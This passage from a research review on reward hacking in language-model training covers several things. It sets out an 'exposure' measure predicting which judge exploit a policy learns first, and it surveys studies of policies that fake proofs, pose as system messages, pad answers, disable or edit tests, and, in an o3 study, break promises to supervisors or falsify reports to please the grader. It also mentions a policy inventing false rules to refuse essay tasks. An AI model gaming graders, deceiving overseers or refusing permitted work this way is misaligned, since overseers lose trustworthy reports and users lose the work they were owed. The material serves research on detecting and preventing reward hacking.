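Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. In these experiments, each step used 32 problems with 8 answers each, or 256 answers. Suppose the judge accepts a certain symbol as the answer to 63% of problems. If the symbol makes up 4% of the policy's answers, its exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5. If it makes up 0.3%, its exposure with the same judge is about 0.5, or one rewarded exploit every two steps.

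The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never gave such answers on its own. Of 174,760 answers, only 19 matched any of the study's 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03.

### Planting the patterns

The researchers therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of the patterns, most of which came from tests by Huang and colleagues. They made three starting policies. In each one, a pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the training examples, and the researchers rotated these doses so that every pattern had each dose once. This made a pattern's dose unrelated to how readily the judges accepted the pattern.

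They measured propensity on 4,000 answers from each starting policy for each set of problems. The original policy had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts, and each easy problem in five to seven. They measured each judge's false-positive rates on 471 other problems. The seven judges ranged from xVerify, which accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, to the highly vulnerable Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Three of the judges were used only to test whether the findings carried over.

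| Judges | Problems | Patterns planted | Runs | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four main judges | Hard | Yes | 12 | 7 |
| Four main judges | Easy | Yes | 12 | 0 |
| Three additional judges | Hard | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hard | No | 3 | 0 |

Each of the 36 runs lasted 300 GRPO steps. Every ten steps, the researchers counted the wrong answers that followed a pattern and that the judge accepted. They classed a run as exploited when the share of such answers for one pattern was at least five percentage points above its starting value in two tests in a row.

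### Which pattern came first

In all 12 runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. In five of them, this pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

| Measure | First pattern named correctly | Exploited pattern ranked above an unexploited one |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 97.4% |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 93.7% |
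| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 84.7% |

The last column covers the 24 runs with the main judges, and guessing would score 50%. The false-positive rate was nearly as good as exposure at separating dangerous patterns from harmless ones, but much worse at identifying which pattern the policy would exploit first. Predicting more exploitation for judges that were less accurate on ordinary answers scored 37.9%, worse than guessing. The 12 runs are less independent than they seem because they started from only three policies.

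No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 led to exploitation in the main runs. This figure is not a general safety limit, because it depends partly on how long training lasts. The researchers fitted a formula to the first exploits:

step at which exploitation starts ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time. An exposure of 6.5 gives about step 41, while 0.5 gives about step 575, well after these runs ended.

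A simpler experiment also suggests that rare exploits mostly take longer to learn. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden bonus for using a particular word. A word that initially appeared in 7.81% of stories took 11 training steps to reach half of them, and one that started at 0.31% took 45. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, had reached 47.7% after 100 steps and was still rising. However, the bonus was automatic, and a judge that usually rejects a pattern can make it disappear instead.

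### Blocking a pattern

To simulate a repair, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern. They chose cases in which exposure and the false-positive rate predicted different exploits, and recorded the predictions before training. Exposure predicted the correct exploit in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none.

In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited. The policy switched to another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

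The missed prediction came from one of these two runs. Exposure was highest for text posing as a system message, but the policy instead learned to claim that an advanced method had confirmed its answer. The judge accepted the false system message on 30% of problems, only slightly more often than it accepted the starting policy's answers (26%). Exposure counts the rewards a pattern earns but doesn't measure whether the pattern earns them more often than the policy's other answers.

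### Planting only two patterns

The planted examples in the main runs made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than would be likely by accident. The researchers therefore trained six more policies with only two patterns each, and examples of the two together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. In each pair, one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate. The table combines the two runs for each pair.

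| Pair and judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of an advanced method | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Yes |
| A, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof, with no proof | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | No |
| B, Qwen2.5-7B | Single symbol | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Yes |
| B, Qwen2.5-7B | Opening phrase | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | No |
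| C, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of a proof, with no proof | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Yes |
| C, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | False system message | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | No |

Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would find in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have given the wrong prediction for pairs A and B, as would propensity alone for pair C. Exploitation began between steps 40 and 60, within the predicted ranges but earlier than the formula's central estimates of 59 to 84.

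### Why hard problems led to exploitation

The policies exploited judges only on hard problems, even though the judges accepted the patterns equally often on easy ones. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. This difference is partly due to how GRPO calculates advantages.

Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a problem. The average reward is then q, so an accepted answer is 1 − q above average and a rejected one is q below it. The squared differences add up to

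8q × (1 − q)² + 8(1 − q) × q² = 8q(1 − q)

The training software divides this sum by 7 and takes the square root to get the standard deviation. Dividing 1 − q by the standard deviation gives the advantage of an accepted answer:

advantage = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is about 1.9 when q = 0.2 and 0.7 when q = 0.64. These acceptance rates are typical of the first ten steps, when the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. So an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem. Some versions of GRPO divide by 8 instead of 7, which makes every advantage about 7% larger but doesn't change this ratio.

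Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a result in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that helps explain the difference. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update for a problem is the standard deviation of the rewards (computed by dividing by 8) multiplied by the average difference in direction between accepted and rejected answers. The standard deviation is 0.40 when q = 0.2 and 0.48 when q = 0.64, so both kinds of problem have similar total influence. But on a hard problem, fewer accepted answers share that influence.

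Rejected exploits also matter, because training makes them less likely. If the judge accepts a pattern 63% of the time and q stays fixed, the pattern's average advantage is as follows.

| Problems | q | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.20 | 1.87 | −0.47 | +1.01 |
| Easy | 0.64 | 0.70 | −1.25 | −0.02 |

On easy problems, the pattern gains nothing on average, because the policy's ordinary answers get accepted just as often. A pattern spreads only if its false-positive rate is above q. Lyu and colleagues tested a score that includes this condition:

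score = propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

In the main judges' runs, the score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. In the run with the missed prediction, it correctly ranked the false system message low but still ranked the actual exploit second. The researchers treated this as a secondary analysis.

The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, but an accepted exploit would still get about twice as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

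### When easy tasks are risky too

Prime Intellect got a different result for easy tasks. In another experiment, it rewarded a model for following writing rules and combined this reward with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". When the model could earn the task reward only by satisfying every rule, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half of the answers after 38 steps. This took 47 steps with one very easy rule, and 77 with seven rules on which the model could gradually improve.

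The difference probably comes from how the rewards were combined. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a correct answer already earned the full reward, so an exploit could not increase it. Prime Intellect added its bonus to the task reward. Once every answer satisfied the easy rule, only the bonus differed between them, so training could reinforce nothing else.

Difficulty can also encourage exploitation without any training, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found for models playing text games. GRPO's advantages can't explain this result. The models may have been more likely to try an exploit when they could not find a legitimate solution, which would raise the exploit's propensity before training began.

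### When a second pattern takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. In three of the four runs with pairs A and B, the other pattern began to increase rapidly 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300.

The condition for spreading explains why. With pair B, the judge accepted about 21% of the starting policy's answers, compared with 69% of answers with the symbol and 86% of answers with the opening phrase, so both did better than average. The symbol spread first because the policy produced it more often. Once the symbol filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, so the symbol had almost no advantage left but the opening phrase still had one.

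The second pattern can also take over only if the policy keeps producing it. In one run with pair A, the claim of a proof had the higher false-positive rate, but the policy stopped making that claim before the higher rate could help it spread. In all six runs where a second pattern emerged, including two main runs and a run with a blocked pattern, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. Someone who blocks the first exploit should therefore check for patterns with higher false-positive rates that the policy still produces occasionally.

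### Mistakes that work on many problems

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a similar condition in a much smaller experiment. They trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, such as 6 × 7. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong number. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong number without changing how many errors the checker made.

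About 13% of the starting policy's accepted answers were wrong. GRPO training lowered this share by 10 percentage points when each wrong number was accepted on only one problem, and raised it by 66 points when the same wrong number was accepted on all 64. The effect changed from a decrease to an increase when the same number was accepted on about 27% of problems.

The network uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on others. Training on each problem where that answer is rejected makes it less likely again. When the researchers trained a separate copy of the network for each problem, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

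Lyu and colleagues measured each false-positive rate with a fixed example of the pattern, or with random text for gibberish, so the rate also depends on how widely the pattern works and differs from the total number of wrong answers a judge accepts. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. After training, the policy was 98.7% accurate if the repair had removed the wrong answer that worked everywhere, and 90.9% accurate if it had removed the scattered ones. With a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The learning rate also affected whether wrong answers became more or less common overall, so the break-even point of 27% may not apply elsewhere.

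How widely an exploit works doesn't determine how much harm it does. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from their rigged arithmetic checker depended on which word it accepted. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start and kept solving most problems, but stopped improving. With "python", it wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned the whole style of answer in which it usually produced the word.

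### Exploits hidden in training data

Outside an experiment, a policy can acquire a high propensity by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had models write a Python expression that combined given numbers to reach a target. A model earned the reward if the tests passed, but it could edit both the problem file and the test file, so it could also earn the reward by changing the problem or disabling the tests. No language model judged the result, and the researchers measured true success with a separate check against the original problem.

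They first fine-tuned the models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did without being asked to when it couldn't find a solution.

Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, several others also learned to cheat, although their cheating rates started near zero. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated, so a small number of examples doesn't affect every model equally.

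The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the tests, but Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, changed the target number. This fits the idea that training favors whichever exploit the starting policy already produces.

Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. Three smaller models generally began cheating sooner with 10% or 20% than with 5%. Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate eventually reached about 80% at every share, so the share affected only the speed. Qwen2.5-3B's rate leveled off at about 19% with the lowest share and around 50% with the higher ones.

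The planted patterns of Lyu and colleagues showed a similar but weaker trend. With the four main judges, exploitation occurred in none of the 112 combinations of run and pattern at the lowest dose, two of 112 at the middle dose and seven of 112 at the highest. The trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Lyu and colleagues also cite CATCH, a 2026 testbed for programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. Unlike Countdown-Code, which isolates the effect of the examples, CATCH found that the timing of exploitation depends on both the model's initial propensity and how hard it is to earn the reward.

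Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning was the most successful repair in Countdown-Code. Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other repair. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with cheating in 10% of the demonstrations. A model trained on both the demonstrations and the reward cheated very little, while one trained with reinforcement learning on the test reward alone quickly learned to exploit the tests.

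### Predicting when exploitation becomes common

A high starting rate doesn't always lead to early exploitation when the rest of the training setup also changes. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the point where half their answers were exploits. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem all affected the timing. More answers per problem could make exploitation happen earlier, as the exposure formula suggests. Starting with easy problems also seemed to speed it up, possibly because this grouped the hard problems later in training, when correct answers were rare.

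Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, estimates how likely the policy is to solve each problem, exploit it or do neither. It learns from earlier runs how a reward on one problem changes these probabilities on others. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the typical timing of exploitation for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. Predictions based on five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs varied so much. They then used the simulator to choose new problem orders, which on average nearly doubled the training time before exploitation became dominant.

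### Flaws that nobody has listed

Both methods depend on knowing what the exploits look like. Lyu and colleagues' software recognized only the 14 patterns they had chosen, and it would have missed the policy that invented rules against writing essays. They also tested only one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A larger policy might find other exploits.

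A low propensity to exploit is also difficult to estimate. The research group EleutherAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on programming exploits and tried to estimate how often it would use other kinds while they were still rare. The group gave the model the beginning of a line of reasoning that might lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that beginning on its own. Early in training, this method estimated three exploits per billion answers, but the measured rate was about three per 10,000. Most of the early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that never mentioned cheating, which the supplied beginnings did not capture.

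Changes in the estimates predicted which kinds of exploit would become common. But the test mainly distinguished a model trained on exploits from models that were not, and EleutherAI called the results inconclusive. The test also used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

Finding an unknown flaw requires someone to independently check at least some of the answers the judge accepted. Collecting more verdicts would not reveal it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the record of a training run, including every answer and verdict, would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Checking was easy for the 14 patterns because none of them contains an answer, so every acceptance is a mistake.

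## How exploitation grows with optimization pressure

Exposure describes the start of training, when a policy first finds a flaw in its judge. As training continues, the proxy reward usually keeps rising, while the intended result rises and then falls. The intended result rises at first because the proxy matches the goal on most of the starting policy's answers, so improving one improves the other. Once the policy has made most of the real improvements within its reach, exploiting the judge's errors becomes the easiest way to increase the proxy reward. If this makes the answers worse, the intended result falls.

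Researchers often plot this curve against the policy's distance from its starting point rather than the number of training steps, because one step may change the policy a little or a lot.

### Measuring the distance

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity that a drift penalty limits:

KL = average of ln(probability after training / probability before training)

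The average covers the answers that the trained policy gives. If each of them has become 55 times as likely as before, the KL divergence is ln(55), or about 4. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, defined the distance as

d = √KL

so d is about 2 in this example. When they trained policies without a drift penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

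They also studied best-of-n sampling, which applies optimization pressure without any training. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original policy is then ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

### The laws of 2022

Gao and colleagues needed a true reward that was easy to compute, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these choices and used them as proxies to optimize GPT-3-style policies. All the reward models were language models that output a number directly, rather than judges that follow written instructions.

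The policies' average gold score, measured from its starting value, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α controls how fast the gold score rises at first, and β controls how strongly further optimization reduces it. Each method has its own values of α and β. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

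The table uses made-up coefficients: α = 1 for both methods, with β = 0.25 for best-of-n and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 1.23 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e (about 2.72), with a score of 1.36, and loses its whole gain by d = 7.4. Best-of-n would need about 24 million answers per prompt to lose its whole gain, so in practice reinforcement learning can apply far more pressure.

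Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the very start, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked at a greater distance and a higher value. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same effect on the scores, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to the safe distance for the other.

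### Why the true reward falls

Random noise alone would not produce a peak. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. The share of any gain in proxy reward that is real is then

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of each gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. The policy would earn less true reward than proxy reward, but its true reward would never fall.

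Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to errors that grow as the policy's answers become less like those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward extra length without limit. This error barely matters at first, but as optimization continues, the policy will eventually write answers far longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer improves them.

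### How well the laws describe later systems

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. The formula fit well, but a quadratic curve in d, like the one for best-of-n, fit about as well. The rise and fall in true reward is therefore better established than the exact formula.

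Gao and colleagues had found no clear law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With K = 8 and plenty of data, the limit is 4σ. If 2pM is only 89, the limit is 3σ, however far the policy moves.

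They varied the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy models from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The best true reward that each proxy could produce rose roughly with √(ln M), so 500 times as many comparisons increased it by only 40%. A curve based on ln M fit nearly as well. The experiments used best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning instead of training a policy. The formula describes the maximum gain in true reward, not the fall that can follow.

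Policies trained on prompted judges, such as the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, often show the same overall curve. But several cases depart from a smooth law. The mathematics policy that learned to answer with a single character changed abruptly, in a way that earlier results would probably not have predicted. The success rate of the robot trained to open the middle drawer never fell, even as wrong-drawer failures increased.

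The policy that refused to write essays is the most serious exception, because its score from the reference judge never fell either. Gao and colleagues had warned that their laws might break down once policies could actively manipulate the proxy. A false rule that leads a judge to approve a refusal comes close to such manipulation.

The shape of the curve also depends on the kind of exploit. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against reward models with three weaknesses. When the model learned to write needlessly long answers, true performance peaked early and then declined. When it learned to agree with users' mistakes, proxy and true performance rose together for a long time before separating. When it learned to cheat on programming tests, true performance collapsed early and ended below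 its starting level.

### Low average error can still lead to a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a learned reward can have low error on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret. Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best possible policy.

Suppose one in 1,000 answers in the training data has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. The learned reward is exactly right about every other answer, and the best of them earns 0.9. The average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximizes the learned reward will always give the answer with a true reward of 0, so its regret is 0.9.

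If the worthless kind made up only one answer in a million, the average error would fall to 0.000001, but the regret would still be 0.9. The average error weights each mistake by how often that kind of answer appears in the data. Optimization then changes how often each kind occurs, favoring the kinds that the learned reward overrates.

A low enough average error guarantees low regret if no kind of answer is too rare. Suppose every kind makes up at least 1% of the data and the average error is 0.001. The learned reward can rank a worse answer above the best one only if it overrates the worse answer, underrates the best one, or both. These two errors can add up to at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, so the regret can't exceed 0.1. But a language model can write so many different answers that almost all of them are far rarer than 1%, and a test set of ordinary answers gives little information about the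 reward's error on most of them.

One response is to make the learned reward pessimistic where data are scarce. Aouad and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and colleagues in which a policy trained on the most likely estimate of the reward can fail, while training on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the relevant behavior.

### An exact reward for every answer

Most experiments can only estimate the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task whose true reward can be computed exactly for every answer. The task uses access rules like those that decide whether a software agent may use a tool. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the rules either allow or block the request. The model must explain the decision by naming the features that caused it.

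There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can check them all. It finds every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the values of the others. The true reward combines two measures:

- Precision is the share of the cited features that matter to the decision.
- Recall is the share of the features in a minimal set that the explanation cites.

true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

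The program also subtracts points if an explanation is too long or states the wrong decision. If three features matter and an explanation cites those three and five others, precision is 3/8, recall is 1, and the reward is 0.55.

The researchers then weakened the checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each flawed reward. They also scored every answer with the exact checker, but did not use those scores in training. The table shows the true reward on 96 cases from rules that the model had not trained on. Before training, the model scored 0.731. Where an entry has two numbers, they come from two runs.

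| What the training reward checked | True reward after training | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Exact true reward | 0.838, 0.905 | – |
| Whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 | Padding |
| Only whether the decision was right | 0.714 | Starvation |
| Features, with 5% random errors | 0.821 | Dilution |
| Features, with 15% random errors | 0.678, 0.648 | Dilution |
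| Features, with 30% random errors | 0.641 | Dilution |
| Features, using rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 | Little or no harm |
| Features, treating similar ones as the same | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Features that a language model found in the text | 0.865 | Little or no harm |

The model hacked the reward by padding its list of cited features. Adding features can only make it more likely that the list guarantees the decision, so the model learned to cite almost all of them. In the two runs with this reward, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. In the first run, the flawed checker gave the final answers an average of 0.940, compared with a true reward of 0.667. The answers did not get longer overall, so a length check would have missed the exploit.

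Starvation happens when every answer to a prompt earns the same reward. The model almost always stated the right decision, so a checker that scored only the decision gave nearly every answer full reward. The model therefore learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Random errors cause **dilution**. They gave the model no particular behavior to exploit, but they weakened the learning signal at every step, and more errors did more damage.

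In the remaining runs, the checker's scores were often inaccurate, but they usually ranked the better of two answers higher. Group-based training depends mainly on that ranking. For instance, the version with a rule deleted gave much lower rewards than the exact checker, but the model learned about as much from it.

### Why generous checkers do more damage

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured two properties of each checker on a set of prepared explanations. Its selection error is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. They called a checker optimistic if it gave more than the true reward on average, and pessimistic if it gave less. They found that

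damage ≈ slope × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

where the damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward. The slope was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and a learning signal in half the steps, an optimistic checker would cost about 0.18 and a pessimistic one about 0.08.

The difference arises because an optimistic checker rewards bad behavior that the policy can learn to repeat. Each undeserved reward makes that behavior more common, which leads to more undeserved rewards. A pessimistic checker withholds reward from good answers, which slows learning but doesn't reinforce bad behavior. Exposure has the same asymmetry because it counts only the exploits that a judge accepts.

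A grader's tendency to accept wrong answers seems to matter most when its errors are systematic. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which the errors were random and rejecting correct answers did more damage than accepting wrong ones.

The researchers repeated the main experiments with different software, models and settings. Training on whether the cited features guaranteed the decision reduced the true reward in all ten new runs, clearly in seven. The losses were smaller than before, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Optimistic checkers again had the steeper slope, though the size of the difference was very uncertain. In one comparison, a model that started out better at the task lost more than one that started out worse (0.087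 versus 0.017), so some skill may be necessary to exploit the flaw.

Only one of the seven flawed checkers used a language model. Claude Haiku only identified the features that an explanation cited, and a formula calculated the reward. This checker ranked explanations fairly accurately, its scores were slightly pessimistic, and it did no measurable harm in a single training run. All the checkers that the policy exploited were formulas. The explanation for the damage should also apply to a judge that accepts empty answers or vague medical advice, but this experiment didn't test such a judge.

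Even the true reward could fail to reveal the exploit on new tasks. When the researchers tested the trained models on real access rules from public software, the model that had learned padding got the highest combined score, 0.779. It cited nearly every feature, which lowered precision only slightly on these rules. Reporting precision and recall separately revealed the padding.

### Models that learn what a grader wants

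The policies in most of these experiments found their exploits by trial and error, but a model that reasons about its grader might find one more directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether training increases reward-seeking, which it defines as the dependence of a model's behavior on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

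The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model. All came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. For each comparison, they did the following:

1. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. According to these documents, the grader prefers one style of code, such as single quotation marks, and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
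2. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style.

If 70% of the first copy's programs use single quotation marks and 30% of the second's do, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. The documents always give the grader and someone else opposing preferences because, in early tests with only one authority, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing.

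The gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late versions of o3 when averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, though the increase was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main sets. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

The researchers also tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

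| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty caused most of the change. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to avoid a penalty, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

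These results are not direct evidence about language-model judges. The paper's main text doesn't identify the graders that rewarded o3 during this run, and the grader in the invented documents is a fictional automatic system for scoring code. The paper also tests two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to exploit their rewards, but their graders were unit tests, short programs that check code. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

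In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a separate study of the same o3 run, OpenAI reports that the model's written reasoning increasingly considered how a task would be scored or monitored, even in tasks where the reasoning did not get longer. A language model acted as a grader in this study, but only to detect such reasoning in the transcripts. The share of safety tests in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The observed rate of successful reward hacking in training stayed very low.

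A model that reasons more about graders therefore doesn't necessarily exploit them more. In a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn to skip difficult tests without thinking about the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well as long as it believes that good behavior earns reward, but it may start behaving badly if it finds a weakness in the grader or concludes that nobody is checking. The evidence for an increase during ordinary training comes from a single run, so other models may differ.

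### Drift penalties, early stopping and fresh data

A drift penalty limits how far the policy moves but not its direction. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy reached. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result could depend on their training settings. In the later experiments with judges that scored essays and advice, the policy exploited its judge at every penalty strength the researchers tried.

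Some exploits are also close to the starting policy. If the starting policy gives a particular empty answer one time in 100, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence from the starting policy of only ln(100), or about 4.6. Learning a difficult skill legitimately might require a larger divergence, so a KL limit tight enough to prevent the exploit could also prevent the policy from learning the skill.

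Early stopping can preserve the best policy found so far, but only if something shows when true performance has peaked. The proxy reward doesn't show this, and measuring progress toward a rubric can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete. The theory by Aouad and colleagues suggests setting a limit on KL divergence in advance, based on how much data the reward model was trained on. In their formula, ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only about 2.3.

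Another option is to stop periodically and train a new reward model on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same distance into k rounds would add

β × d × ln(k)

to the final gold score. With the sample coefficients for reinforcement learning, four rounds would raise the score at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. This is probably too hopeful, because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances simply add up. But it fits the earlier finding by Christiano and colleagues that fresh human comparisons stopped agents from exploiting a learned reward.

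### An auditor trained against the policy

Beigi and colleagues tried to remove the reward for exploitation without holding back the rest of training. Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, first trains two models against each other. The Hacker is a copy of the starting policy, trained to score highly on a fixed reward model. The Auditor is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker also earns more reward when the Auditor misses an exploit, and the Auditor keeps training on the exploits it missed.

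The researchers then train a new policy with the reward

adjusted reward = original reward × (Auditor's probability)^γ

where γ controls the severity. In a test on answers that all had high original rewards, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer with the first probability keeps 79% of its reward and one with the second keeps 4%. The original rewards of the two groups were almost identical, so no threshold on the reward could have separated them.

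The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The retrained reward model learned from the Hacker's answers but had no Auditor.

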